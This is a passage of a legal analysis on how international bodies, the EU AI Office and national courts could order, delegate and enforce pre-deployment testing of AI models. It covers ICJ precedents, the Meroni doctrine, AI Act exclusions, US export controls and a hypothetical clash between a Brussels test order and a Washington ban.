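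A testing body created by treaty could use the same reasoning to sign contracts with developers, rent computing power and bring a claim on behalf of an evaluator whom a member state had mistreated. It almost certainly could not claim an implied power to make a company hand over a model. Governments rarely give up that kind of authority without saying so, and a court would probably expect the treaty to grant it explicitly.

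An organisation's implied powers are also limited to its subject. In 1996 the International Court of Justice refused to answer the World Health Organization's question about whether using nuclear weapons was lawful. The judges accepted that the organisation could deal with the health effects, but thought that legality was outside its field. A body set up to measure what AI models can do might also be acting outside its field if it began to rule on which military uses were legal. The Network is in a weaker position still, since it has no treaty to infer powers from.

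A member that votes against an activity may still have to pay for it if the activity is within the organisation's powers. The Soviet Union refused to pay for UN forces in Egypt and the Congo, and France refused to pay for the Congo force. Both argued that the General Assembly could not charge them for such operations. The International Court of Justice rejected that argument by nine votes to five in *Certain Expenses of the United Nations* (1962). It held that once the Assembly had divided the costs, each member had to pay its share, provided that the spending served the UN's purposes.

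The judges gave objectors little room to avoid this duty by disputing the UN's powers. They presume an activity is lawful if it looks appropriate for one of the UN's stated purposes. Each part of the organisation decides, at least at first, what its own powers are. If the wrong part approves an operation, the irregularity is an internal matter, and members may still have to pay.

Suppose a testing body has similar budget rules and a majority approves a $2 million test of an American model. If the United States pays 25% of the budget, it would owe $500,000 towards the test even though it voted against it.

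The 1962 opinion was advisory, so it did not ensure that the UN could collect the money. In a later budget debate, one delegate still called the financing a violation of the Charter, according to a UN record. Some governments helped fill the gap by lending the UN money, and Norway bought twice as many UN bonds as others had expected, according to another UN record. In 1964 the United States tried to take away the Soviet Union's vote over the arrears. The Assembly held most of a session without formal votes to avoid the question, and the United States gave up in 1965. The duty to pay is settled law, but members may not want to enforce it against a great power.

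### How much can the EU delegate to an agency?

The main EU limit comes from a 1958 Court of Justice ruling on scrap metal charges. The High Authority, a forerunner of the European Commission, had made steel companies share the extra cost of imported scrap, and it left private-law agencies in Brussels to work out what each company owed. Meroni, an Italian company, refused to pay, and the Court annulled the demands against it.

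The judges held that the High Authority could delegate only "clearly defined executive powers" that a court could check against objective criteria. It could not delegate wide discretion. That kind of delegation "brings about an actual transfer of responsibility", according to Sven Giegold's *Assessment ECJ Case C 270 12 and relevance for the SRM* (2014). *Meroni Behind the Scenes* (Patrin, 2021) reconstructs the dispute from the court's archives. Meroni had complained that big steel companies dominated the agencies that set everyone's payments, so the case concerned fairness as well as legal form. A small AI company might make a similar complaint about a testing agency whose experts came mostly from its largest rivals.

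The court applied the rule more generously in 2014. The EU had allowed its securities regulator, ESMA, to ban short selling in an emergency. Short sellers sell shares they do not own in the hope of profiting from a fall in the price. Britain argued that this gave an agency too much political discretion, and lost. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-270/12 United Kingdom v Parliament and Council* (2014), ESMA could act only if:

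- there was a threat to financial markets or stability that crossed borders;
- national regulators had not dealt with it adequately;
- it had consulted the EU's board for systemic financial risk;
- it reviewed each measure at least every three months.

European Law Blog's *The legal limits to 'agencification' in the EU?* (2014) adds that the judges gave weight to ESMA's technical expertise and to people's ability to challenge an agency's decisions in court, which was much less clear in the older cases.

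An EU testing agency could therefore do more than advise. It could probably suspend sales of a model for three months if the model failed a published test and no national authority had acted. It would have a weaker legal case for deciding whether a model's benefits to science outweigh the risk of cyberattacks. Patrin thinks the 2014 judgment left the boundary unsettled, and it is hard to say how much discretion a court would allow an agency in a field where the tests are disputed.

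An agency can avoid the problem by proposing decisions for the Commission to approve. The Single Resolution Board, which deals with failing banks in the euro area, for example, draws up a plan that the Commission has 24 hours to endorse or object to. In 2024 the Court of Justice held that the board's plan for Spain's Banco Popular had become binding only through the Commission's endorsement.

The AI Office does not need this arrangement because it is part of the Commission, so no discretion passes to a separate agency. The *Meroni* rule could still matter when the Commission hires outside evaluators. They can run the tests and report the results, but the Commission itself should decide whether the risk is serious enough to restrict a model. If the AI Office were made an independent agency to keep it out of the Commission's trade negotiations, its discretion would be more tightly limited.

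### What the AI Act excludes

Article 2 of the AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever uses them. If a company sells a system to both an army and hospitals, the Act still applies to its civilian use.

The exclusion also refers to AI systems, meaning finished products, not the general-purpose models inside them. A model that the public can use therefore stays under the AI Office's supervision even if soldiers use it too. A version that a company trains only for an army is a harder case. Mythos 5 would not easily qualify for the exclusion, since private companies used it to protect ordinary software.

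Article 2 also preserves each member state's responsibility for its own national security. This does not give governments a veto. The Court of Justice ruled in 2020, in a case about French rules on storing phone and internet records, that a government cannot escape EU law just by citing security. But France could probably refuse to give the Commission information about a military version of a Mistral model, since the EU treaties let a member state withhold information if disclosing it would harm its essential security interests. The United States cannot use that provision, which protects only member states.

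A separate exclusion may cause more trouble for pre-deployment testing. The Act does not cover research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. A developer could cite this exclusion to refuse a compulsory test before release. The Commission could answer that some duties plainly start before release, such as the duty to notify it of a very large training run. The exclusion is settled law, but how it fits with these early duties is open to argument.

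### When a national constitution gets in the way

Even a government that has joined a body may be unable to make its courts enforce the body's decisions. The leading American example is the D.C. Circuit's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), which concerned methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. The parties to the Montreal Protocol had agreed that the United States could use 8,942 tonnes in 2005 for needs they accepted as critical, of which 7,659 tonnes could be newly produced or imported and the rest had to come from existing stocks. They also told governments to take account of their stocks before allowing new production.

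The Environmental Protection Agency allowed the full 7,659 tonnes without deducting stocks that seemed at least as large as the country's whole allowance. The NRDC, an environmental group, sued but lost, because the judges found that the parties' decisions were political commitments, not law that an American court could enforce.

The judges gave two main reasons. First, nothing in the Protocol suggested that such decisions would bind national courts. Second, if the decisions did count as law, Congress would either have handed lawmaking to an international body or let that body change a treaty without the Senate. They imagined a treaty with Germany and France to save fuel, and a later meeting where officials agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles an hour. They thought nobody would say that the officials' agreement had changed American law.

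The ruling is narrow. Congress had written the Protocol's "adjustments", the tighter limits that parties can adopt without ratification, into the Clean Air Act, but had not done the same for other decisions. One of the three judges, Harry Edwards, stressed that the holding was "precise and limited". Opinio Juris' *NRDC v. EPA* (2006) noted that commentators were more interested in the constitutional warning, but the judges had deliberately avoided deciding that question. In 2008 the Supreme Court similarly held in *Medellín v. Texas* that judgments of the International Court of Justice do not automatically become enforceable American law.

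If the United States joined a testing body and the members voted to examine a new model, that vote alone would not be enough to get an American court order against the developer. Congress could solve this by requiring developers by law to admit the body's testers. The law would be safest if it stated that duty and left only technical details to the body. It is still unsettled whether Congress could promise to enforce all the body's future decisions.

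European constitutions can also cause difficulty. In March 2015 the European Central Bank (ECB) began a programme of buying government bonds to raise inflation, and by November 2019 it and the national central banks held about €2.1 trillion of them under the programme. The EU's Court of Justice approved the programme in 2018. Germany's highest court, the Federal Constitutional Court, disagreed in *ECB decisions on the Public Sector Purchase Programme exceed EU competences* (2020). It found that the ECB had not shown that it weighed the programme's benefits against its effects on savers, banks and government finances. It also held that the Court of Justice had exceeded its powers by approving the purchases without a proper check.

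The German judges ruled that the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, would have to stop taking part in the programme unless the ECB justified it within three months. The ECB supplied its reasoning, the German parliament accepted it, and the purchases continued. European Sources Online's *BVerfG Judgment regarding ECB’s Public Sector Purchase Programme (PSPP)* records that the Court of Justice responded by restating its sole power to rule that an EU institution has broken EU law. Neither court has accepted the other's claim to final authority.

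A German court could in theory forbid German officials and public laboratories from helping with a test if it found that the Commission had exceeded its powers in ordering it, in a way that was both obvious and structurally significant. That is a high standard. Even then, the Commission's own staff and experts from other countries could continue the test. The Commission could reduce the risk by recording why each test is necessary and what less intrusive methods it considered, since the ECB's main problem was that it had not given its reasons.

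### How export controls apply to testing

How far American export controls can block a test depends on what the testers receive.

| Kind of test | Fairly settled | Open to argument |
|---|---|---|
| Foreigners download an open-weight model | Export rules generally do not cover published software | Whether the government could restrict future open releases |
| The developer sends closed weights abroad | The government can require a licence to export controlled software or technology | How far a private letter can extend this to allied governments |
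| Foreigners inspect the model at an American office | Showing them controlled source code counts as an export | Whether weights are more like source code or a compiled program |
| Foreigners send questions over the internet | Official guidance since 2009 has treated access to computing power as not in itself an export | Whether the model's answers reveal controlled technology |

In January 2025 the Commerce Department published a rule requiring licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It abandoned the rule that May, before companies had to comply. In June 2026 it relied on a private letter to Anthropic instead.

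American export controls continue to apply to American software and technology abroad, so sending a model to Europe early does not put it beyond American law. A company that already runs a model in an Irish data centre may still need a licence to show the model's weights to a French evaluator. Each deliberate violation carries up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million.

Other home states can do the same. China has restricted exports of some algorithms since 2020 and could use similar rules to stop a Chinese developer from sharing an unreleased model.

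### If Brussels orders a test and Washington forbids it

Suppose that on 1 March the AI Office uses Article 92 to order an American developer to open its newest model to European testers by 1 April. The model is already on sale in Europe. On 10 March the US Commerce Department sends the company a letter forbidding it to give any foreigner the access the AI Office ordered.

The company would probably start by asking the department for a licence for the named testers. American officials are supposed to decide within 90 days, so the answer might not come until June. Meanwhile the company could ask the AI Office for more time and show it the letter, if it's allowed to. The Act allows for a "structured dialogue" in which a company explains its own tests and safeguards, although Christoph describes this as a step before the AI Office asks for access. The AI Office could suspend the order for a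 few months to return to that step.

They could also look for a test that satisfies both governments. The Commission could appoint independent American citizens to examine the model at the company's offices in the United States and send only their findings to Brussels. A letter that bars access by foreigners would not obviously prevent this. The Commerce Department might object that detailed findings reveal controlled technology, but it would be much harder to argue that about a plain score or a statement that the model passed. This may be the best compromise, although the Commission would have to trust evaluators whose government opposed the test.

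If there is no compromise, the company can challenge the American letter in court. This would be difficult because Congress has exempted export-control decisions from the law that ordinarily lets courts set aside unreasonable acts by agencies. The company could still argue that the department had exceeded the powers Congress gave it or had violated the Constitution, for example by restricting speech. But American judges tend to defer to the government on national security, and a duty under EU law is not a defence to an export violation.

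The company normally has two months, plus ten days for distance, to ask the EU's courts to annul a decision. It would therefore have to sue by about 11 May, before it knew whether it would get an American licence. It might first have to show that the AI Office's order was a binding decision that it could challenge. To have the order suspended in the meantime, it would need a plausible case and evidence of serious harm that money could not repair. The threat of prison for its staff would be strong evidence of such harm.

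The main legal question would be whether the American prohibition excuses the refusal. No EU court has decided this under the AI Act. The nearest ruling may be a 2021 case about a German phone company that cut off an Iranian bank after the United States restored sanctions. EU law forbade companies to obey those sanctions, but the Court of Justice told the German courts to consider whether enforcing that law would cause the phone company disproportionate harm, and whether the company had applied to the Commission for an exemption. By the same reasoning, a developer that promptly sought an American licence should be in a better position than one that refused without seeking one.

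The Commission could answer that American courts are no more lenient with foreign companies. In a 1987 case about a French aircraft maker, the US Supreme Court held that American courts could order a company to produce documents even though French law prohibited disclosing them. Such a law can affect the penalty for withholding documents without removing the duty to produce them.

The Commission would then have to decide whether to fine the company, which it can do only for intentional or negligent violations. The refusal would be deliberate, but the company would argue that it had no real choice. Any fine must also be proportionate, so the maximum of 3% of turnover seems unlikely for a company that had tried everything else. A heavier fine would be easier to defend if the company had encouraged Washington to write the letter.

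The Commission could instead restrict or withdraw the model, but it would have to show that the company had broken the Act or that there was a serious systemic risk. The missing test might have been its best source of evidence. The Commission could argue that nobody should sell a powerful model in Europe if regulators cannot examine it, which is reasonable as policy but not yet settled law.

No international court is likely to resolve the dispute. Only states can bring cases to the International Court of Justice, so the EU cannot sue there. A member state could try, but the United States withdrew its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction in the 1980s. If the United States agreed to a treaty on AI testing, that treaty could give the court or an arbitration panel authority over such disputes.

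An easier precaution would be a multi-year licence for named European testers to examine American models. The Commerce Department could still revoke it, and American judges would probably not intervene. But withdrawing permission already given to an ally is harder to do quietly than asking a company not to share its next model.
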